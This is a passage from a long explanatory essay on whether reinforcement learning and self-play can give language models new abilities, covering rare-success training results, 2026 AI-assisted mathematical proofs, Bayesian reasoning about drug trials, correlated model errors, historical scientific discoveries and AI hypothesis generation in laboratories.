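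Reinforcement learning with gold labels seems to change a small number of important decisions rather than make the model more confident about everything. The untrained model may still make those decisions some of the time. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small Qwen model solved 29 school problems after training that it had got wrong before, but the untrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. These problems were easy, and harder ones might give a different result.

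Mixing the two models also kept more of the untrained model's variety. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some of the loss at large *k* may therefore be a side effect of current training methods that could be avoided without giving up accuracy.

### When successes are rare

A model can't learn from a success it never has, so one remedy is to give it more attempts at each problem. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 attempts per problem. More training of the same kind made the model worse, but with 512 attempts per problem it began to improve again. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 8% in 16 attempts and 92% in 512.

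More attempts can also keep right answers from becoming less probable. When the algorithm makes one right answer more probable, it may take probability from others that happened not to appear in the sample, and a sample of 512 attempts misses fewer of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from using too few attempts. The higher scores support this, but they don't by themselves show that the model can solve problems its untrained version could never have solved.

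Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a success can be before training fails. They trained small language models from scratch, each on nine million simple text games, so they knew exactly how often the models had seen the right move. In one game, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and then only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the best move is to switch to the hammer.

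When this switch appeared in one in 23 of the relevant decisions in the games, reinforcement learning usually taught the models to make it, at least with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in one in 232 or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training even made the switch rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. These failures look like the limit that Yue and colleagues describe, but 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when the one-in-232 models got four or eight times as much training.

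The best predictor was the number of groups of attempts in which the hammer would win at least once. If *w* is the chance that one attempt switches at the right moment and wins, and *N* is the size of a group, each group adds

1 − (1 − *w*)ᴺ

to the expected total. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when the total was about 35. The chance was about one in ten with a total of 10 and nine in ten with a total of 80. For a switch ten times rarer than one in 232, the formula calls for about 40 times the original amount of training. The models had at most 85 million weights, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

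When the total number of attempts was fixed, very large groups did worse, because a second success in the same group adds little. The improvement from 512 attempts per problem may not conflict with this, because large groups also nearly doubled the speed at which Liu, Lu and colleagues' hardware could generate answers. Their model may have benefited from more attempts in total as well as from keeping more of its right answers.

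### The ladder argument

Suppose a proof needs three tricks, and a model has a 1% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. But suppose there are easier theorems that need only the first trick. The model proves one of these about once in 100 attempts, a checker picks out the valid proofs, and training on them makes the trick routine. Theorems that need the first two tricks then take about 100 attempts each, and the original theorem takes about 100 attempts after another round of training.

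If the model needs about 35 successes to learn a trick, the three steps take 10,500 attempts in total, while learning the whole proof directly would take 35 million. The untrained model would have a 99% chance of failing all of 10,000 attempts at the original theorem, yet after training it would prove the theorem routinely. Each round only made a rare success common, which is all that sceptics say training does, but together the rounds produced an ability that the starting model lacked in practice.

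The argument depends on an accurate checker, because a majority vote would reject a right answer this rare, and an imperfect judge would accept many wrong answers along with it.

The argument also assumes that the easier problems exist and that practice on them helps with the harder ones. In the chest experiment, practice could carry over completely. One model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, but its probability of switching tools there still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned the general rule of trying the other tool. Some of Bailey and colleagues' results with Lean also fit this assumption. For the last 300 theorems their system proved, the easier problems that the conjecturer had written for each theorem were increasingly at a useful level of difficulty as the solver came closer to proving it. One would expect this if the easier problems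 were helping the solver reach the harder ones, although a solver that was getting better for other reasons would also find more of these problems solvable.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer hard mathematics problems after training on a mix of hard and easier ones than after training on the hard ones alone. The mix contained 256 problems that the model almost never solved and 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. Replacing the easier problems with even easier ones made the result worse. The paper attributes this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the others. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, choosing a closely related easy problem reduced the interference but didn't remove it.

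Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution and having it finish the rest worked better. What it learned carried over to the same problem without the hint, and this training increased the share of hard problems it could solve within 16 attempts by about 10 percentage points. A general supply of easier problems may therefore not be enough, and a model may need practice problems that lead to a specific hard problem, like the variants AlphaProof practised on.

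Other researchers also supply the missing steps from outside. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a teacher model's worked solutions to a few problems, half of which the models could barely solve and half of which were slightly too hard for them. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. In 538 cases across the five models, the untrained model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. The trained models solved 226 of these. Some of the 226 were probably luck, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 46% of the time. But average pass@256 also rose by 9.8 points.

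Ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points in the same experiment, but the effect varied widely between models. On AIME 2024, pass@256 rose from 23.3% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B and fell from 53.3% to 36.7% for a Llama model. Qwen3-8B also improved on the other two benchmarks, while the Llama model got worse on both. So training without a teacher doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve, and the result seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

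*SWE-growth* (2026) reports a similar shortage of successes in self-play on software repair. In 47 of 63 groups, every attempt failed. After brief training on a teacher's solutions, the model could solve three of five such tasks some of the time. The sample is very small, but it shows how a loop can generate plenty of tasks and still give the solver little to learn from. The teacher's solutions also bring in outside information, so the loop is no longer closed.

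### Research mathematics in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades or longer. These results go far beyond anything in the experiments with small models, but they are harder to interpret because much less is known about where the ability came from.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of its Claude model had raised the figure to 67.2%.

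A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried about 650 ideas, and all failed. The staff member told it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs, checked ideas against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. The human messages were mostly encouragement. In total, Claude produced 31 million tokens. It downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. Anthropic's staff then worked with it to produce a version that Lean could check.

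The new bound combines existing ideas. In 1973, Hugh Montgomery developed techniques for studying the zeros under the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh showed how to use these techniques without that assumption. Claude combined this work with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. None of the mathematicians had done this, but Claude could hardly have done it without their papers.

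In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting an infinite speed. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026), the model used an approach developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge on a related problem and adopted the same method. OpenAI denied this.

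In October, OpenAI published proofs of 377 results. Almost all of them came from a simple prompt, according to *Transformation* (2026), Quanta Magazine's weekly report on AI in mathematics. Later that month, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, came with both an ordinary proof and one in Lean.

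A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, followed on November 20. Human guidance mattered much more than it had in August. Alpöge used expert knowledge to steer Claude through many attempts. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine thought the proof drew on practically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

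Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Several independently written programs then checked the proof, so it is very unlikely to exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

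### How the models got there

These results are very strong evidence that a system can reach important new conclusions by reasoning from verbal premises. Proving the Riemann hypothesis required no measurements, and even Claude's numerical checks in August were calculations from the definition of the zeta function. The premises had been available for years, but nobody had found a way to put them together.

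These results are much weaker evidence about self-play. Anthropic describes how Claude searched for the August result but not how the company trained Claude, and Scientific American describes OpenAI's model only as internal. These accounts don't show how much of either model's training used problems the model had set itself, and how much used human-written solutions, expert ratings or answers from other models.

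The systems also weren't closed while they worked. Claude could download papers, and in November it had months of guidance from an expert. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a model trained on human writing, working with a mathematician who knew which directions looked promising, whereas Schaul imagined a closed system producing it.

Searching for a proof is also different from training. In August, Claude failed 650 times before it found something, and going by Anthropic's account, its weights may not have changed between attempts. Pass@*k* measures success after many failures, and a checker makes a rare success valuable by picking out the one valid proof. For research, a model that solves a famous problem once in 10,000 attempts is better than one that solves easy problems every time, so a training method that raises pass@1 while lowering pass@10,000 could be a step backwards.

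To learn what self-play contributes, researchers would have to train a copy of a model in a closed loop with Lean, then test the original and the copy on problems neither had seen, giving both the same papers and the same amount of computation. The experiments on smaller models come closer to this comparison than any of the famous proofs do.

### Proofs and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

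The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later illustrates the difference. Alpöge didn't release a version for human readers because Claude's attempts to write one came to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they had hoped to learn from a proof why it is true and to gain methods for other problems.

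This may be temporary, because Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, probably soon, and a correct proof gives them something definite to work from. The August result was already much easier to follow. Two Anthropic mathematicians wrote a short note on it for experts, and two outside specialists examined the paper.

For a self-play loop, the objection is partly about the reward. A system that earns +1 for each verified theorem earns nothing extra for proofs that people can learn from. Developers could also reward short proofs, since a program can measure length, but a short proof can be as hard to understand as a long one. Someone has to show a proof to mathematicians to find out whether it helps them understand something.

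## Why thinking alone does not settle facts about the physical world

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a huge amount of work but no new observations, because the axioms of mathematics already determined the answer. Nothing comparable determines whether a new drug will work. Suppose someone collected every true statement written about the drug, the disease and the human body before the first trial. Those statements could all be true whether or not the drug prolongs lives, so reasoning from them alone can't establish whether it does.

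In logic, mathematics and the game of Go, whether an answer is right depends almost entirely on the system's own rules. Most language is about things outside language, such as how the liver works. Mathematicians can add an axiom to settle a statement that the existing ones leave open, but assuming that a drug works does not make it work.

The text will usually favour one world over the other, even if it rules neither out. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the drug works, once the text is taken into account, are

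odds before × P(text | drug works) / P(text | drug fails)

The fraction compares how probable the text would be in the two worlds. Calculating it may take a lot of thought, but once someone has calculated it correctly, further thought about the same text adds nothing.

### A thousand opinions and a hundred patients

Suppose half of all patients with a certain cancer survive for five years on the usual treatment, and a new drug either makes no difference or raises that share to 60%. Suppose also that the two possibilities are equally likely given everything anyone has written so far.

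If a company asks a language model 1,000 times whether a drug works and gets 700 yeses, the samples measure how often the model tends to answer yes, to within about three percentage points. That tendency depends on the training text. The answers all come from the same weights, so they can't be counted as independent evidence about the drug. The same 700 to 300 split from 1,000 independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time, would multiply the odds that the drug works by 1.5⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰.

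The model's tendency may still be useful to someone who hasn't read the literature. If models had leaned towards yes for 60% of the drugs that later worked and 40% of those that failed, learning that this model leans towards yes would multiply that person's odds that the drug works by 1.5. Once the person knew which way the model leaned, the company could not raise those odds further by drawing more samples. Finding out how reliable the models were would also have required trials of those earlier drugs.

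Now suppose doctors give the drug to 100 patients and 60 survive. To compare how probable this result is under the two possibilities, each survivor contributes a factor of 0.6/0.5 and each death a factor of 0.4/0.5:

(0.6/0.5)⁶⁰ × (0.4/0.5)⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

The odds go from even to 7.5 to 1, so the probability that the drug works rises from 50% to 88%. If 50 patients had survived, the probability would have fallen to about 11%, and with 55 survivors it would have stayed close to 50%. A real trial would also need a group of patients who didn't get the drug, in case the usual survival rate had changed.

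A drug trial is informative because what happens to the patients depends on whether the drug works, whereas a model asked a thousand times whether it works, with no new data, would give the same thousand answers either way.

### Uncertainty about consequences and about facts

People can be uncertain because they haven't worked out what follows from the information they have, or because that information leaves the question open. Thinking reduces only the first kind of uncertainty.

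Most questions about the physical world depend both on what existing findings imply and on facts that must be measured. Suppose one paper reports how quickly an enzyme breaks down molecules like a new cancer drug, and another reports how much of that enzyme the liver contains. Together they imply that the drug will leave the blood within an hour, too soon to reach the tumour. A model that combines these findings might lower its estimate of the chance that the drug works from 50% to 10% without an experiment. But if nobody has measured how strongly the drug binds to its target, the model can only work out what would follow from each possible value.

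It is hard to tell in advance how much thinking could reduce an uncertainty. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao* (2026), Patel suggests that many fields have a large "deductive overhang", meaning conclusions that people could draw from existing data but haven't. Tao gives the example of researchers who used already published papers to study how often scientists read the work they cite. References often contain small typing errors, so the researchers counted how often the same error passed from one paper's reference list to the next, which suggests copying without checking.

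Some people expect the overhang to be enormous. The blogger titotal examines a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about a superintelligence connected to a webcam. Yudkowsky claims that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as its leading one. For a falling apple, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam could show. Listing both theories takes only computation, so a superintelligence might manage it, but it couldn't tell from the video which one was right.

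### What extra reasoning does for recall

A closed loop can improve a model only if something in the loop can tell good answers from bad ones. It was unclear whether a model can do this for plain facts, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often a given fact appears in the training data. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) avoided this problem by using 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease.

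Researchers trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten wordings of each fact. They then asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was. All the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. More training usually closed this gap, but training on unrelated facts reopened it. The models soon lost the ability to name the cure, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

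Song and colleagues found almost no gap on trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues think this may be because the models had seen those facts often enough to both state and recognise them. A loop might therefore help a model with facts it half remembers, by having it suggest several cures and keep the one it recognises. But the models could recognise Hoibalbali only because of the training sentences, and without those, no amount of self-questioning would have taught them about it.

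Another problem is that models can keep accepting a claim after it has been corrected. When the researchers rewrote all the sentences to name a new cure, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Real reports of new findings also seldom state that the old finding is false, so a model that has read an early study in favour of a treatment and a later trial against it might accept both conclusions.

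The researchers also tested commercial models on real closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice has the right score of such a game and Bob has a wrong one, and they ask the model about each, it will accept only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

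So the models could often check a fact they couldn't state. The table gives percentages averaged over the three kinds of record, at low and medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Effort | States the fact | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Low | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4 | Medium | 45 | 90 | 61 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Low | 30 | 71 | 54 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Medium | 31 | 91 | 43 |
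| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 64 | 86 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 62 | 89 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Medium | 62 | 90 | 77 |

More reasoning made almost no difference to how many facts the models could state. It mainly made the two GPT models more likely to answer yes, whether the statement was true or false. The study includes two answers about old lottery draws that relied on guesses about the source of the numbers, not on information about the draw. One was based on the assumption that the numbers were right because such questions usually use real data, and the other on the suspicion that someone had made them up as a test.

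Scores and lottery numbers are an extreme case, since hardly anything else a model knows implies them. The researchers also didn't test high reasoning effort. More reasoning would probably help more on a question about a drug than it did here, because some of the uncertainty would be about what follows from things the model already knows.

### Mistakes learned from the same text

Models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not fully independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select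 that model's answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a benchmark whose questions have three wrong options. Two models choosing among these at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The models tested agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. The more accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes, so better models may not fix the problem. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share-index value about 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

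These results concern several models that answer the same question. For training, it also matters whether errors on different questions are related. In the mathematics that Wilson and colleagues studied, the errors were mostly unrelated, so they largely cancelled out. Errors learned from text might not cancel out. Suppose a popular textbook is wrong about how the liver handles a class of drugs. A model that learned from it might overestimate how long every drug in the class stays in the blood. If the model labels its own training questions about these drugs, the labels will all be wrong in the same direction, and adding more such questions won't cancel out the error.

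There is little direct evidence of this so far. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether answers to questions that need the same missing knowledge tended to be right or wrong together. Independent answers from one model showed no detectable pattern. Across 24 models, little pattern remained after accounting for differences in overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters.

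This is evidence against misconceptions that affect many questions in some models but not in others, but only weak evidence against errors that come from text all the models have read. If a misconception makes every model get the same two questions wrong every time, the results don't vary, so the test can't detect a correlation between them.

*Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum essay, compares a language model talking to itself with an isolated group of people. People who oppose the minimum wage tend to oppose it more strongly after discussing it with each other, partly because they mostly hear arguments on one side. The essay predicts that a model's beliefs will likewise become more consistent without becoming more accurate overall. The author is very unsure of this, and an analogy with people is weak evidence about training. But without outside information, a model can only check whether its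 beliefs are consistent. If it has a false belief about the liver, it can make its beliefs consistent by changing the true ones that conflict with it.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made a well-known version of the sceptical argument in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on Kelly's blog, The Technium. Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that no intelligence could discover how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Even a simulation of a cell has to be tested against real cells, and those tests can go no faster than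 the cells do.

*Think Twice* (2013) replies that a more intelligent reasoner needs less information to reach a given conclusion. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. A superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser intelligence would learn from a thousand. The essay also cites a study in which half the participants recognised a six-by-seven-pixel portrait of Napoleon, which contains about 168 bits.

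The Napoleon example supports the reply less than it seems to. Picking one face from 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits, so 168 bits could easily be enough. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like because artists had painted him from life, so they were relying on earlier observations to interpret the new one.

The claim about ten experiments is more plausible, and the cancer drug shows how it could come true. Suppose a model works out from the drug's structure that it should help mainly patients with a certain mutation. If the model is right, the drug raises their survival from 50% to 90%. Doctors treat ten such patients and nine survive. Comparing this possibility with no effect gives

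(0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5) ≈ 40

If the odds were even beforehand, the drug now has about a 98% chance of working in these patients. Ten well-chosen patients have provided stronger evidence than 100 patients with all kinds of tumour. But the model can't reduce the number of patients to zero, since it might be wrong about the mutation.

Kelly and *Think Twice* disagree less than their tone suggests. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, and *Think Twice* accepts that experiments are necessary. They mainly disagree about how many experiments a superintelligence would need and how quickly it could run them. The answer probably varies a lot between fields, depending on how much of the uncertainty is about what follows from existing knowledge.

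### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated that planet's mass and orbit from existing observations. In 1846, astronomers pointed a telescope at the predicted place and found Neptune.

Mercury wasn't following its predicted path either. Its elliptical orbit slowly rotates, and it was rotating 43 arcseconds (about 0.012 degrees) per century more than the known planets could explain. Astronomers again inferred an unknown planet, this time closer to the Sun, and named it Vulcan. Some reported seeing it, but Vulcan doesn't exist. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra rotation.

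The discovery of Neptune is a good example of what *Think Twice* describes. The observations of Uranus already contained the information, and the calculation narrowed the search from the whole sky to one small part of it. But the same kind of reasoning, applied to the same theory and a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, predicted Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Nothing in the argument itself showed that it would succeed for Uranus and fail for Mercury, so astronomers had to check by observation.

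Even searching the sky didn't settle the matter at once. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026), an essay by Patel, points out that a follower of Newton who couldn't find Vulcan could still suppose that the planet was too small for the telescope or hidden by a cloud of dust. Either explanation, if true, would have been another success for Newton's theory.

The case of Mercury also partly supports the optimists, because Einstein's explanation needed no new observations of the planet. A sufficiently good reasoner could perhaps have found general relativity among the possible explanations decades earlier. The theory would have been a strong candidate because it gives the 43 arcseconds without any adjustment. But physicists had more reason to trust it after 1919, when photographs of a solar eclipse showed starlight bending by about the predicted amount.

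Tao told Patel about Johann Bode, an astronomer who fitted a formula to the distances from the Sun of the six planets known in Kepler's time. The formula left a gap between Mars and Jupiter, where no planet was known. Uranus fitted the formula when it was discovered, and so did Ceres, which filled the gap, but Neptune's distance was far off. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, was also based on only six planets. It turned out to be right, but Tao thinks Kepler was lucky.

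### Theories that take centuries to confirm

If observation has to decide, developers might try to use it as the reward. Some people expect AI to be especially good at science because experiments can test theories much as a checker tests a proof. Patel argues the opposite, on the grounds that major theories are confirmed too slowly and too ambiguously for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (the "RLVR" in the essay's title).

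Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. Ptolemy's rival model, which put the Earth at the centre, had been adjusted over many centuries and predicted the planets' positions more accurately. A training loop that rewarded accurate predictions would have made an AI model less likely to propose Copernicus's idea.

A reward for simplicity might not have helped either. Copernicus insisted on uniform circular motion, which Patel says required more epicycles (circles upon circles) than Ptolemy's model had, but Tao describes the Copernican model as much simpler. If people who know the history disagree about which theory was simpler, developers would have trouble writing a program to decide.

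Copernicus's theory had the advantage of explaining why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, which follows naturally if the Earth is moving too. It also predicted that Venus should have phases like the Moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, made the same predictions. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should also appear to shift slightly over the year. Friedrich Bessel first measured such a shift in 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

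A similar case in chemistry began in 1815, when William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Most measured weights were close to whole numbers, but chlorine's was about 35.5. Prout's followers suggested that impurities explained the difference, but no chemical reaction could remove any. They then suggested that the weights could include simple fractions, but better measurements gave 35.46, which made that less plausible. Almost a century after Prout's proposal, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave the same chemically but have different masses. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a mass close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which averages about 35.5. For decades, more accurate measurement would have lowered the reward for an idea that was largely right.

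Patel concludes that a society of AI scientists would need individuals that stick with their own unpopular theories for a long time. Tao thinks it may never be possible to train AI with a reward for fruitful ideas, as one can for solving narrower problems, because how fruitful an idea proves to be depends partly on what other people later do with it.

These arguments are about major theories, and much of science is more like the drug trial. The results take five years, but counting survivors gives a fairly clear answer. Even for major theories, some of the delay came from slow thinking. Kepler made the Sun-centred model more accurate than Ptolemy's by replacing Copernicus's circles with ellipses. This took many years of calculation, but the observations already existed, because Brahe had spent decades recording the planets' positions. An AI with the same records might do the calculation in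 a day.

A training loop could therefore let a model develop a theory for a while before scoring it, which would help with theories like Copernicus's but much less with Prout's. A model might have suggested isotopes as one explanation for chlorine's atomic weight of 35.46, but it could not have confirmed this until somebody physically separated them.

The best answer to Patel may be to check an AI's theories against past discoveries. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system only what people knew before a breakthrough, such as one in 1905, and seeing whether it can rediscover the theory. The paper presents this as a test of creativity, but developers could in principle also use it for training. They would not have to wait centuries to learn whether the AI's theory was right, because later scientists have already settled the question.

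This would require a model that hasn't read about the breakthrough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to pretend it is 1905 doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text. Researchers have begun to train models only on old text. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Later knowledge can still get in, for example through a modern edition of an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this by asking such models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model with a 1913 cutoff and no later knowledge would be a natural one to ask about Mercury, since Einstein hadn't yet completed general relativity.

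However, history may not supply enough examples for training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used tens of thousands of questions, but there are perhaps a few dozen theories on the scale of relativity. A model could learn to produce those without getting better at finding new ones. The correct answers also come from Bessel's telescope, the eclipse photographs and the instruments that separated isotopes, so training on them still depends on empirical feedback that people collected long ago.

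## Getting physical evidence into the loop, and what it costs

A model can't learn whether a drug works by reasoning alone. It needs outside results, but these don't have to come from a new trial. Researchers have already published an enormous number of measurements, and a loop can use them by doing little more than reading them. New experiments are more expensive, and some take years.

### Connecting separate literatures

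In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment from reading alone. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks, usually in the cold, in which blood stops flowing to their fingers. Some papers reported that these patients' blood was unusually viscous, and others reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The two groups didn't cite each other, and nobody had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes the general method, which is to find one literature that links A to B and a separate one that links B to C, then ask whether A affects C. Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge".

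Researchers at Albany Medical College then ran a trial with 32 patients, who took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before the cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. Fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no known cause, but not those who had it because of another disease. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for the method. The trial was small, but it measured the size of the effect and showed which patients benefited.

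Finding a link like this is easier than knowing that it deserves a trial. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program listed everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more refined measure. Anyone who worked down the first list would have tested 1,024 other things before fish oil, though some of those might also have been useful.

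### AI hypotheses in the laboratory

Language models can do much more of this work than a program that counts connections. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which copies of the language model Gemini propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in tournaments. The hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system used more computation on a question. The ratings came from the tournaments, so they show that Gemini ranked later hypotheses above earlier ones, but not that the later ones were more often true.

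The researchers therefore tested some of the ideas on cells. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them stopped leukaemia cells from growing. Some of these already had evidence in their favour. The system then had to suggest drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this cancer. Experts picked three, and only one, KIRA6, had much effect. In one type of leukaemia cell, 10 nanomolar halved growth, compared with 180 in non-cancerous cells. But two other types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so raising the dose to treat those would probably harm healthy cells first.

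*AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same system with a scientist. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein to prevent liver scarring, and the scientist chose two others after reviewing the literature. In miniature livers grown from stem cells, blocking two of the system's three targets prevented scarring, while blocking the scientist's two did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. The comparison is too small to show that the system chose better. If the five targets were divided at random into a group of three and a group of two, both of the targets that worked would land in the group of three 30% of the time.

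Even a real measurement can mislead if the system analyses it badly. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that looked for treatments for a common cause of blindness. After reviewing about 550 papers, the system concluded that drugs should help cells in the retina clear away waste, and it suggested 30 candidates. People tested five of them and returned the data. The system then suggested more, including ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. The system's analysis found that ripasudil increased waste clearance 7.5-fold, but a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Such analyses involve choices about which cells to count. If a training loop had used the system's figure as the reward, it would have been about four times too high.

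Published literature is also incomplete. Gottweis and colleagues note that their system can't read papers behind paywalls and generally has no access to negative results. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one will get a positive result, and that may be the only result published. A model that reads every published paper would then conclude that the drug works.

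### Rewards from text and events

A loop can also turn recorded evidence into a training score without anyone writing questions. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a model reason before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document, and reward it if the prediction is right. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, do the same with whole sentences:

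1. A program splits a document into sentences and hides the rest of the document from some point on. In a second version of the task, the model also sees the sentence after the hidden one.
2. The model reasons step by step and writes what it expects the hidden sentence to be. It makes eight attempts.
3. A second language model compares each attempt with the real text. The reward is 1 if the attempt has the same meaning as the start of the hidden passage, and 0 otherwise.

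If the document reports on a drug trial and the hidden sentence gives the survival rate, the reward depends on what happened to the patients. He and colleagues therefore count such rewards as external, unlike rewards based on majority votes. The second model is a judge, but its task is easier than grading proofs because it is given the right answer.

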